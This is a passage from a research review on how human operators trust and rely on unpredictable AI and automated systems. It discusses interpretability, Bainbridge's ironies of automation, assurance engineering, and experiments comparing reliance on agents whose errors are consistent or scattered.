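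Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can trust a model and be badly wrong about it, so they don't claim that people trust only what they can anticipate. They call trust warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, they propose secretly making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. Trust that comes from a polished screen design wouldn't fall, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. To predict from this definition that operators will avoid unpredictable models, one must also assume that operators notice when they can't anticipate a model, which experiments would have to test.

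Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the widely held view that military AI should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. The reasons matter even when a system does what people expect. Pomerleau's vehicle did what he expected for the wrong reason, by following the grass, until it came to a bridge and swerved. Someone who knew the reason could have foreseen the swerve without having seen one before.

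Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks operators should get these reasons from the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of training a second model to explain the first. Unless the second model matches the original perfectly, in which case it could replace it, it is wrong for some inputs, and the operator can't tell which. Even a second model that predicts the original's outputs well may calculate them differently. For example, a model may predict rearrest from age and criminal record without using race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model could imitate the original fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would be misled into thinking the original uses race.

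Rudin instead recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for people in the field to follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is just as accurate. With only two entries, about 2% of files would contain an error, and a judge could see at once what the model leaves out.

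Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, at least for data that come as meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results mattered more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data. Similarly, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only where "absolutely necessary", and doubts that they ever are.

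The best objection to all this is that it requires more foresight than anyone has, and explanations that operators may not need. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood makes both points in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), using Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a program that follows fixed rules. Operators need to know what the drone would do in a given situation, and they can often know that without knowing why. For example, soldiers can lawfully use a missile that homes in on radar signals if they know when it works and when it doesn't, which they can know without being engineers.

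Holland Michel can accept the point about foresight, since his example already separates the drone's own predictability from uncertainty about the tunnels. He also leaves open how much predictability each use requires. The point about reasons is harder to answer. The best reply is that the missile follows a rule its users can learn, whereas nobody can list the situations in which a learned model will behave differently. To predict what the model will do in a new situation, an operator has to know which features of the situation affect its behavior, and reasons can reveal those features. This reply works well for unfamiliar situations but less well for routine ones, where a long record could support the same predictions.

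Rudin's remedy also works only for some tasks. She argues that developers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation, so operators of language models can't choose an interpretable model that performs equally well.

### A good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium steadies mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that medicine should not treat opaque models as a special problem. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) disagrees with London. It summarizes his central claim as that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why.

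The argument is strongest where scientific knowledge is patchy, because plausible explanations are often wrong there. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but by then it had been used to justify years of needless harm.

Preferring simpler models can also lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients in a screening programme have a dangerous disease. A model that doctors can understand finds 900 of them, and an opaque one finds 940. A hospital that chooses the first model for its clarity misses 40 more patients. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk.

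The pneumonia model's low-risk rating for asthma patients is correct as a prediction of who is likely to die given the care that hospitals already provide. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide who needs that care. On this view, hospitals should define the question precisely, test the model on that question and forbid other uses. Making the model simpler might not help, since doctors could read a rule about asthma and still mistake it for a medical fact.

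Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because a doctor has to act on its output. In the screening example, suppose doctors act on 97% of the correct warnings from the model they understand, but on only 90% of those from the opaque one. They then treat 873 patients using the first and 846 using the second, so the less accurate model does more good. A drop in compliance of about four percentage points would be enough to cancel the opaque model's advantage. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for models they understand is a prejudice, developers have to take it into account if they want anyone to benefit from their tools. Their objection is to the assumption that accuracy should always take priority, not to opaque models themselves.

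Someone who believes in records can answer that hospitals should then record the right thing, for example by running a trial that compares how many patients recover with doctors who use the tool and with doctors who don't. If doctors ignore the tool, the trial will show it. This is a good answer, and it turns the dispute into a question about what doctors do.

Even with such a trial, the comparison with drugs has a weakness. A drug's chemistry stays the same from batch to batch, but a developer may retrain a model every few months. The new version can match the old one's score while answering many cases differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. A model's track record therefore applies only to one version, used on one kind of patient, and it can become outdated without anyone noticing.

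### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) also accepts opaque models, but wants a particular person to know them well. Wood argues that people who work with opaque systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs.

The argument is that trust has never required transparency, since people trust each other without being able to see into each other's minds. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to mean that someone is reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. An opaque weapon could earn at least three of these descriptions: capable if it hit its targets, reliable if it kept doing so in many different conditions, and ethical if it held back when a target was unclear or civilians were close. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be sincere.

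Dogs are a useful comparison because they are well trained and usually reliable, but still opaque and able to act against their handler's wishes. Wood considers two other comparisons that military writers have used. Child soldiers are too unpredictable to be a good comparison, and using children as soldiers is a separate wrong. The centaur, half human and half horse, suggests that person and machine act as one, which hides the possibility that the machine will do something its operator never intended.

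A handler's knowledge is hard to write down. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including a faster, more frantic kind that means Buddy has found food and hopes to eat it before anyone stops him. But a stranger who was told this wouldn't know what sniffing to compare it with. An animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general much better than Wood might still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

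Military organisations would have to do a lot to adopt the proposal. Wood wants handlers to be present while engineers train the system, to learn what data it is trained on, and to try to trick or break it. In the field, handlers decide whether to "take off the leash", and should halt a strike that seems too dangerous to civilians. They are responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for the dog. After a mission, they help to find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. An army that bought a finished system would miss most of this, much as someone who buys a trained dog can't expect it to obey straight away.

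The difficulty with comparing models to dogs is that people can see when a dog is frightened, but a model that fails because of corrupted training data or enemy jamming may look exactly as it did the day before. Wood acknowledges this difference. He also acknowledges that a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, while a dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog. In a footnote, he concedes that handlers need some technical knowledge too, and that familiarity may produce trust without producing accurate predictions. The second concession is important because if time spent with a system makes handlers more confident but no better at foreseeing its failures, their trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

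Wood answers that handlers learn the limits of their knowledge. Someone who has repeatedly broken a system in training knows that it may do anything in a new environment, and will keep it under close control there. Wood also assumes that the system is predictable enough to use lawfully, and would rule out one that wasn't, so his proposal is less permissive than it first appears. Taken literally, it would exclude most present uses of commercial models, because the operators had no part in training the models. Wood admits one drawback, that handlers may become attached to their systems, and cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

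### Supervision wears away the skill to correct

Rudin and Wood both count on an operator who can step in when the model is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that such operators will exist for long. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the controls and take over in emergencies.

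Taking over is a skill that fades without practice. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Inexperience is most harmful in an emergency, when the usual actions may not work. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and understand what they have tried out. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

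Operators who take over suddenly also lack a sense of what is going on. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

Watching isn't easy either. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A person also can't keep up with checking a computer that decides faster and uses more information. If managers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how a person could judge which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the operator "has been given an impossible task."

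Learned models make this problem worse. The controllers of 1983 followed rules that an engineer had written, so a patient operator could work out afterwards whether the computer had followed them. A learned model has no such rules to check against. It also tends to need less help as it improves, so its operators get less practice at correcting it and are less ready when they have to.

If this is right, some reluctance to rely on machines is healthy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. The operators were keeping up skills they would need in an emergency, though the managers presumably saw disuse of the automation. Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and calls the variability in how people work,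 which designers often try to remove, "an indispensable asset".

The main objection is that operators who practice on real cases can harm people by making mistakes. A simple example shows when the benefit outweighs this harm. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 cases. An operator who never works by hand catches half of the model's errors, while one who works every twentieth case by hand keeps enough skill to catch 90% of them. The operator gets 3% of the cases worked by hand wrong.

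| Model's error rate | Errors left if the operator never works by hand | Errors left if the operator works 1 case in 20 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | about 25 |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 16 |

The practice prevents about 25 errors with the weaker model but causes about 11 with the better one, and the operator makes almost all of those 11 on the practice cases. The two policies lead to the same number of errors when the model errs on about 0.37% of cases. So reluctance that protects people from a mediocre model can harm them once the model becomes good, and operators may not notice when that happens.

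Bainbridge would reply that the practice should move to a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. That answers much of the objection, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching operators general problem-solving strategies. She also expects the most successful automated systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work, and this could be a drawback for a hospital that bought a model to save money.

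The table also treats all errors alike. If the errors that only a skilled operator would catch are the ones that destroy a plant, practice may be worthwhile even with a very good model. But this argument supports reluctance only when it maintains operators' skills or leads them to check carefully, since rejecting good advice at random doesn't make anyone safer.

Bainbridge and Rudin both want people to be able to follow how a machine makes decisions. Rudin asks for readable models partly so that people can combine them with what they know. Bainbridge argues that operators can't supervise a computer they can't follow. If they have to check its decisions in detail, it must make them by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

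### Limits that someone else has tested

Passengers rely on an aircraft's autopilot without needing to predict what it will do, because engineers tested it and a regulator approved it. Assurance engineers, whose job is to show that a system is safe enough to use, extend this reasoning to operators. They ask whether the whole system, including its people and backup equipment, stays within acceptable limits under stated conditions. On this view, an operator's confidence or unease is not evidence of whether it does.

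One reason to consider more than the operator is that some failures happen too fast for a person to respond. Bainbridge accepts this, although she is mostly concerned with keeping operators capable. A nuclear reactor that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and making its controls easier to understand wouldn't remove that need. Bainbridge writes that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

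A second reason is that a single operator sees too few failures. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses and an operator uses it 20 times a day. The operator will see a failure about once every two years, and would need about 20 years to see ten. A manufacturer that collects reports from 1,000 such operators will see ten within a week. Wood's handlers could learn faster by provoking failures in training, but they would see only the failures they managed to provoke. For rare failures, pooled evidence will almost always be better than one person's experience.

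Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust extrinsic because it rests on an evaluation of the model's behaviour rather than on an understanding of how the model reasons. The evaluation can come from experts, from the model's results in use or from a set of test cases. Patients trust doctors in much the same way when they know the doctors graduated from a demanding medical school. But the evaluation must also be trustworthy. The test cases must resemble the cases that will matter, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the score must measure what people are counting on. A test of average accuracy, for instance, can't show that a model treats racial groups equally.

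The best objection to tested limits is that they still depend on the operator's judgement. A limit applies only under stated conditions, and someone has to notice when those conditions no longer hold. If engineers approve a vehicle for dry roads, somebody has to decide whether the road is dry. If that person is an operator who hasn't touched the controls for months, Bainbridge's problems return. Responsibility is also a problem. A doctor who knows that a model has a proven failure rate of one in 10,000 still can't tell whether the patient in the room is the one. And as Jacovi and colleagues point out, the experts who vouch for a model may have nothing to lose if it fails.

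An assurance engineer would reply that a machine can check the conditions too, for example through a runtime monitor that switches to a safe fallback. Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm system itself isn't working, and her advice includes "alarms on alarms" where necessary. The layers needn't continue forever, because each can be simpler than the one it monitors, and engineers can test a speed limiter far more thoroughly than a neural network. Whoever set the model's limits can answer for them, as a drug's manufacturer and regulator do, while the doctor remains responsible for using the model within those limits.

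This reply is convincing where a simple device can measure the conditions that matter, such as a sensor that detects rain or a blocked camera. It is much less convincing where the danger comes from something nobody thought to measure, like the extra care that asthma patients had received. Engineers can narrow the approved uses until few such surprises remain, but then the model may no longer be useful enough to justify its cost. Whether the other three views apply to the most dangerous systems depends heavily on how much methods for setting such limits can achieve, which is a technical question.

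### Where the views part

Four questions separate these views, and none of them can be settled by argument alone.

The first question is whether unpredictability itself makes operators rely on a model less. If two models make the same number of errors, but only one makes them in a pattern operators can see, operators who want to predict a model's behavior have a reason to prefer that one, while those who judge a model by its past results have no reason to prefer either. If Bainbridge is right, a long run of good results would make operators less watchful with both.

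The next question is whether anyone can help operators predict a model. Rudin would make the model readable, and Wood would let operators train alongside it. Both methods could fail by making people feel that they understand the model when they don't.

Hatherley and colleagues expect many doctors to avoid tools they can't understand, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that people stop looking closely at tools that usually work. The same doctor might do both, resisting a tool in the first month and following it without thinking by the end of the second year.

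Finally, if a regulator can approve a system whose individual outputs no one can predict, its operators may not need to predict them either, as long as they keep to the approved conditions. Otherwise, operators remain the last safeguard, and relying on a model they can't predict is much harder to justify.

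## Whether unpredictability itself lowers reliance, or only errors do

Unpredictable models often make more errors, so an operator who avoids one may simply be avoiding errors. To find out whether unpredictability itself lowers reliance, researchers have to compare how much people rely on two equally accurate systems, one whose errors follow a pattern and one whose errors don't.

Equal accuracy is hard to arrange, because two systems that are equally accurate alone may not be equally accurate when a person uses them. Suppose two agents help someone aim at a target. The first aims 30 pixels too far right on average, with a random scatter of 40 pixels. The second is centered on the target on average, but has a random scatter of 50 pixels. Both have a root-mean-square error of 50 pixels, since 30² + 40² = 50². But a person who notices that the first agent aims too far right can correct for it,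 which leaves only the 40-pixel scatter. If that person prefers the first agent, the reason may be its predictability or that they hit more targets with it.

Reliance is also hard to measure here because, as with aids A and B earlier, sensible people may accept a larger share of outputs from an aid whose errors they can't foresee. Researchers have instead used trust ratings, time spent on corrections and money bids.

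### Consistent and scattered errors

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair comparison. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fell on cities. An agent moved the crosshair, while the player fired and could take over the aiming at any moment. Each player worked with five agents, one of them perfect, for three 90-second rounds each. In simulations without a player, two of the other agents hit about 70% of the missiles and two hit about 30%. Within each pair, one agent's aim leaned in a constant direction, such as above and to the right, and the other's only scattered.

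| | Good agent, constant lean | Good agent, scattered | Poor agent, constant lean | Poor agent, scattered | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 11) | 7.82 | 6.28 | 2.16 | 2.17 | – |
| Seconds of manual aiming per round | 5.3 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| Missiles destroyed | 82% | 72% | 60% | 58% | 64% |

Among the good agents, players trusted the one with consistent errors more, spent half as long correcting it, and found it less tiring to work with. This is the best evidence that unpredictable errors lower reliance when accuracy is equal.

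The last row of the table gives a reason for doubt. Players destroyed 10 percentage points more missiles with the consistent agent than with the scattered one. They improved on the consistent agent's solo score by about 12 points and on the scattered agent's by about 2. They saw the missiles land, so their trust may have depended on these results. The time spent aiming is also ambiguous. Half the correction time doesn't have to mean half as many corrections, because someone who has learned that an agent always aims too high can fix each shot with the same quick adjustment.

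Players aimed by hand for about as long with the poor agents as with no agent. They had more or less stopped relying on either one, and they did slightly worse than when playing alone. Being able to predict an agent's errors helps little if the agent is too poor to be worth using. Trust in both agents may also have been too close to the bottom of the scale for any difference to appear.

The study has other weaknesses. It measured trust with a single question. It treated the paired agents as equally accurate because a test found no significant difference between them, but that does not show that their accuracy was the same. Each player tried all the agents within an hour, so differences between them were probably more obvious than they would be to someone who uses one system for years.

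### Learning where an assistant fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of errors more finely, using the defect-spotting game described earlier, where accepting a correct judgement gained 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Players earned more when the errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares or small circles". They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

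The researchers then made the rule less dependable. In the clean version, the assistant was wrong on every object that fitted the rule and right on all others. In two other versions, it was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and the share of players who made the best choice still rose towards 100% over the game. That share stayed near 50% in the last version, where the assistant was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of those that didn't.

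Two calculations weaken what looks like strong evidence that scattered errors stop people from relying on an assistant sensibly. First, accepting a judgement on an object outside the rule earned 4 cents in the clean version, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) in the last version. Players who refused good advice in the last version gave up very little, so they had little reason to learn.

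Second, the assistant's accuracy probably changed as well. If a fifth of the objects fitted the rule, an assistant that was wrong on 85% of those and on no others would be wrong on 17% of all objects. Adding the errors outside the rule would raise that to 29%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance, but they don't report the assistant's accuracy in each of the random versions, so the extra errors could explain some of the difference. They also had only 25 workers per version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who were trying but were confused by the random errors.

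The game measured earnings and correct choices but included no questions about trust. It is good evidence that people can use a clean pattern, but weaker evidence that they avoid an assistant without one.

### Errors on easy tasks

A model can also surprise people by failing at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. For some people the aid missed easy targets, and for others it missed difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult targets, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

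People seem to have assumed that an aid that can't find an obvious target must be very bad at finding hidden ones. That would be sensible to assume about a person, but it can be wrong about a machine. Consistent with this explanation, Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) both found that people gave a model lower accuracy estimates when it failed at tasks labelled easy. If this explanation is right, easy errors lower reliance because people expect more errors to follow, and unpredictability itself may not contribute.

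A larger and more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

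The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was smaller than one might expect. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time would value the chance at 45, 35 or 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, while the actual bids fell by 6. Some of the gap is reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well.

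The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable and so lower the bids. They now think the experiment didn't vary predictability much, because "it fails on simple diagrams" is an odd rule but as easy to spot as "it fails on complex diagrams". They distinguish between how well a tool's failures match what people expect and how clearly people can see where it fails. Their experiment changed the first and left the second about the same. On this reading, it shows that people can tolerate strange errors, but provides little evidence about errors with no visible pattern.

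This result doesn't rule out an effect. The researchers planned the sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 1 or 2 cents. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard diagrams did. In an exploratory analysis of the people who saw five errors, those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams, perhaps because they had weaker expectations about how AI tools behave.

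A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. If many participants did this, bids for particular diagrams could have changed a good deal while the average bid hardly changed.

Easy errors may have mattered much more to Madhavan and colleagues' participants than to the people bidding on diagrams partly because the participants could search for the targets themselves. When the aid missed something they could plainly see, they learned that they were sometimes better than the aid. The bidders could only pay for the tool or do without it. Easy errors may mostly change how people compare a machine with themselves, which would matter a great deal to a radiologist or a pilot.

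### Watching a model without using it

In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) set out to test Jacovi and colleagues' idea that trust depends on being able to anticipate what a model will do. Twenty-four employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, watched four simulated models identify letters as S or H. Two models were right 60% of the time and two 90%. In each pair, one model was equally accurate on both letters and the other was more accurate on one.

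| Model | Better letter | Worse letter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, even | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60%, patterned | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 90%, even | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90%, patterned | 95% | 85% | 90% |

The researchers told half of the participants beforehand which letter the patterned models handled better. If anticipation builds trust, this warning should have helped.

The warning made no significant difference. Participants trusted the 90% models more than the 60% models whether or not they had received it. In recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, one late response to errors was larger with the 90% models, whose errors were rarer and so presumably more surprising. But participants who had been warned reacted just as strongly as the others to errors on the worse letter, which they should have expected. Stites and colleagues conclude that people learn what to expect from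 a model by watching it and that they have trouble using a written description.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of predictability than it first appears. Participants made no decisions with the models' answers and had nothing to lose, so trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, wasn't involved. They gave their ratings after watching a model label 160 letters, by which time those who hadn't been warned about the pattern could have found it themselves. Each group had only 12 people. The researchers also never directly compared trust in a patterned model with trust in the equally accurate even one, the comparison that matters most here.

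In one result that points the other way, participants who watched the patterned 60% model, which was 80% accurate on one letter and 40% on the other, rated it as more trustworthy on the letter it handled better. Ratings did not differ between the letters for the 90% model, where the accuracies were 95% and 85%. The paper's discussion says that ratings did not distinguish between the letters, which is therefore wrong about the 60% model. Someone who keeps track of a model's accuracy on each kind of case is already learning its error boundary, so the claims that trust follows accuracy and that trust follows the pattern of errors do not really conflict.

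Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, also found that trust mostly followed performance. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside an automated partner. The partner reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it found. It moved up and down in rows, wandered at random, or went straight from one odd circle to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from about 0.2 when the partner reported 20% to about 0.55 when it reported 100%. The researchers could largely predict average trust without knowing how the partner moved.

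Even so, the partner's performance explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. In an earlier analysis, from 2021, Dekarske and Joshi found higher trust in partners whose movements were easier to read. Predictable movement also changed what people did. They kept away from the area that a row-by-row partner was going to cover. The experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of predictability from that of performance, since a partner that wanders at random will also come across fewer circles. Predicting a partner's path is also different from predicting its mistakes.

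### People may not notice

Unpredictability can directly lower people's willingness to rely on a system only if they notice it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with six statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". Two statements are about whether the person has seen enough of the system, two about whether it behaves consistently for reasons they can identify, and two about whether they can predict what it will do. The answers were so closely related that the researchers recommend averaging them in most cases.

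In a first study, 200 people saw examples from an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. People rated the system about two points lower when it was largely random than when it was consistent and they had seen many examples. So people can notice unpredictability, and the questionnaire can detect it.

In a second study, 200 other people used a program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. It made some regular mistakes, such as labelling "Not bad!" as negative. For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, so the program could give the same sentence different labels. Participants saw 20 labelled examples, including two sentences that appeared twice, and then predicted how the program would label new ones.

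The noise made people's predictions of the program worse, by about 15 percentage points as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since nobody can predict random noise. Surprisingly, people with a noisy program felt just as able to predict it as people with a noiseless one. Over the whole study, how predictable people found the program barely correlated with how well they predicted it (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). People with more trust in the program tended to predict it less accurately.

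Schuff and colleagues suggest that people confused their own understanding of the reviews with an understanding of the program. People can easily tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so they can easily feel they know what the program will say. They have no such opinion on whether an orange triangle belongs in class A, so in that task they had to go by what they had seen. If this is right, professionals may make the same mistake as the people reading reviews, because a doctor looking at a scan also has strong views about the right answer. However, a doctor may be better at spotting individual wrong outputs, which neither study tested.

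The noise had no significant effect on trust, but the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. Only 25 people used the program at each level of noise, so a larger study might find an effect. Each person saw only one version, so unlike the players in the missile game, they had nothing to compare it with. Participants also did not have to rely on the program for anything.

Some of the people the researchers interviewed while developing the questionnaire didn't want a fully predictable system. One wrote that if AI is too predictable, "I wonder what the point of having it is." Stites and colleagues similarly argue that a model would be hard to justify if the user could foresee its every output. This is a fair objection to asking for predictable outputs, but it doesn't apply to predictable errors, because an operator can be surprised by a model's answer and still know that the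 model is usually right about cases of that kind.

### When caution improves results

Lower reliance can also be useful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simple flight simulation in which they had to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated system that monitored the engines. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers and alternated between more and less reliable periods for others. After a while, the people with the constant system missed far more of its failures than the others did. When watching the automation was their only task, people caught failures well whether or not its reliability was constant.

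This result supports Bainbridge's warning about operators who stop watching closely, and shows that they do so mainly when they have other work. A system that sometimes performs worse can keep people alert, but the experiment doesn't isolate unpredictability, because the constant system also failed at moments nobody could foresee. People using the varying system may have stayed alert simply because they had recently seen it make several errors during a bad spell. Deliberately making a good system worse from time to time to get the same benefit would be hard to justify when the errors could kill someone.

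### Aversion to algorithms

People often cite "algorithm aversion" as evidence that operators avoid machines they can't predict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term after a series of experiments in which people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

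These forecasting experiments show that people can overreact to errors, but they don't compare predictable errors with unpredictable ones. In the diagram experiment, by contrast, people cut their bids by less than the errors seemed to justify. The two findings are compatible, because people had a human alternative in the forecasting experiments but not in the diagram experiment.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) addressed the question more directly by studying how people choose between a model and human judgement when outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best possible model is often wrong. People were less willing to use the best model when outcomes were more uncertain, and often preferred human judgement even though it was worse on average.

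Their explanation is that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, and much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. Suppose a model's forecasts are always 16 points off, while a person's are 1 point off half the time and 36 points off the other half, an average of 18.5. If how bad an error feels equals the square root of its size, the model's errors always feel like a 4. The person's feel like a 1 or a 6, an average of 3.5, so the person seems better even though the model is more accurate on average.

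In this example, people reject the more predictable forecaster for one whose errors vary more, because the latter offers a chance of being almost exactly right. So a doctor who prefers their own judgement to a model's in an uncertain field isn't necessarily looking for predictability, and may even be accepting less of it.

### What could reconcile the results

The results fit together fairly well if people respond mainly to how well they perform with a system and how much effort it takes. The unpredictability of errors would then matter mainly when people could have used a predictable pattern to do better.

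| Experiment | Could people use a pattern in the errors? | Did less predictable or more surprising errors lower trust or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Daronnat and colleagues, good agents | Yes, by correcting the aim | Yes |
| Daronnat and colleagues, poor agents | Little, as they mostly aimed by hand | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | Only by changing their bids for some diagrams | Not significantly |
| Schuff and colleagues, reviews | No, as nothing depended on it | Not significantly |

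On this account, an operator who can override a model case by case will come to prefer one with clear weak spots. A manager who has to accept or reject a model as a whole will care about how many errors it makes. Someone who hasn't noticed that a model is unpredictable may keep relying on it until its errors cause them problems.

Madhavan and colleagues' experiment fits less well. Their participants could have ignored the aid on easy targets and kept following it on difficult ones, but they trusted it less on both. They seem to have judged the aid's general ability by a few striking mistakes. A complete explanation has to include such judgements as well as people's actual results.

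The main rival explanation is that people dislike not knowing what a system will do, and would give something up to avoid it even if it made no difference to their results. The missile game fits this explanation too. No experiment described here rules it out. When people could use the pattern, their results improved. When they couldn't, the researchers didn't compare a clear pattern with a hidden one while something was at stake.

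### An experiment that would decide

Anthis and colleagues propose a useful first half of the necessary experiment. They would keep their diagram task but make the failures harder to predict, either by tying them to an inconspicuous cue, such as unusual characters in a label, or by making them random. They would also tell some participants the pattern. The researchers expect a hidden pattern to lower reliance more than a clear but surprising one.

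If they were right, the reason would still be uncertain, because people who can't see the pattern in the tool's errors might also expect to waste more money on tasks where it fails. The second half of the experiment would have to remove that difference. Suppose everyone works with an aid that makes exactly 20 errors in every block of 100 cases. For half of the participants, the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of case, and for the other half, they fall at random. Within each half, some people can override the aid on any case, while the rest must decide before each block whether to use it for all 100 cases or for none.

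In the all-or-none version, both aids give 80 right answers per block, so knowing the pattern of errors has no practical value. If people still bid less for the aid with random errors, they dislike unpredictability itself. If they bid less for it only when they can override the aid on individual cases, they are responding to the better results that a pattern makes possible. Before the bidding, participants should also predict the aid's performance on some new cases and fill in Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire. That would show whether a lack of effect means people don't mind unpredictability or haven't noticed it.

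Such an experiment would have to be large. Anthis and colleagues needed nearly 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 cents. Detecting a difference half that size with the same method would take about four times as many, roughly 2,300. Researchers could recruit that many people online, but not that many air traffic controllers or radiologists. They could study fewer professionals by having each use both aids, as the players in the missile game did, though switching between the aids would make the difference between them easier to notice than it is at work.

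## Whether explanations, confidence scores and practice let operators predict a model

Operators who can override a model benefit greatly from knowing where it fails. Developers have tried to give them that knowledge by explaining each output, attaching a confidence score to it, forecasting failures with a second model, and letting them practise.

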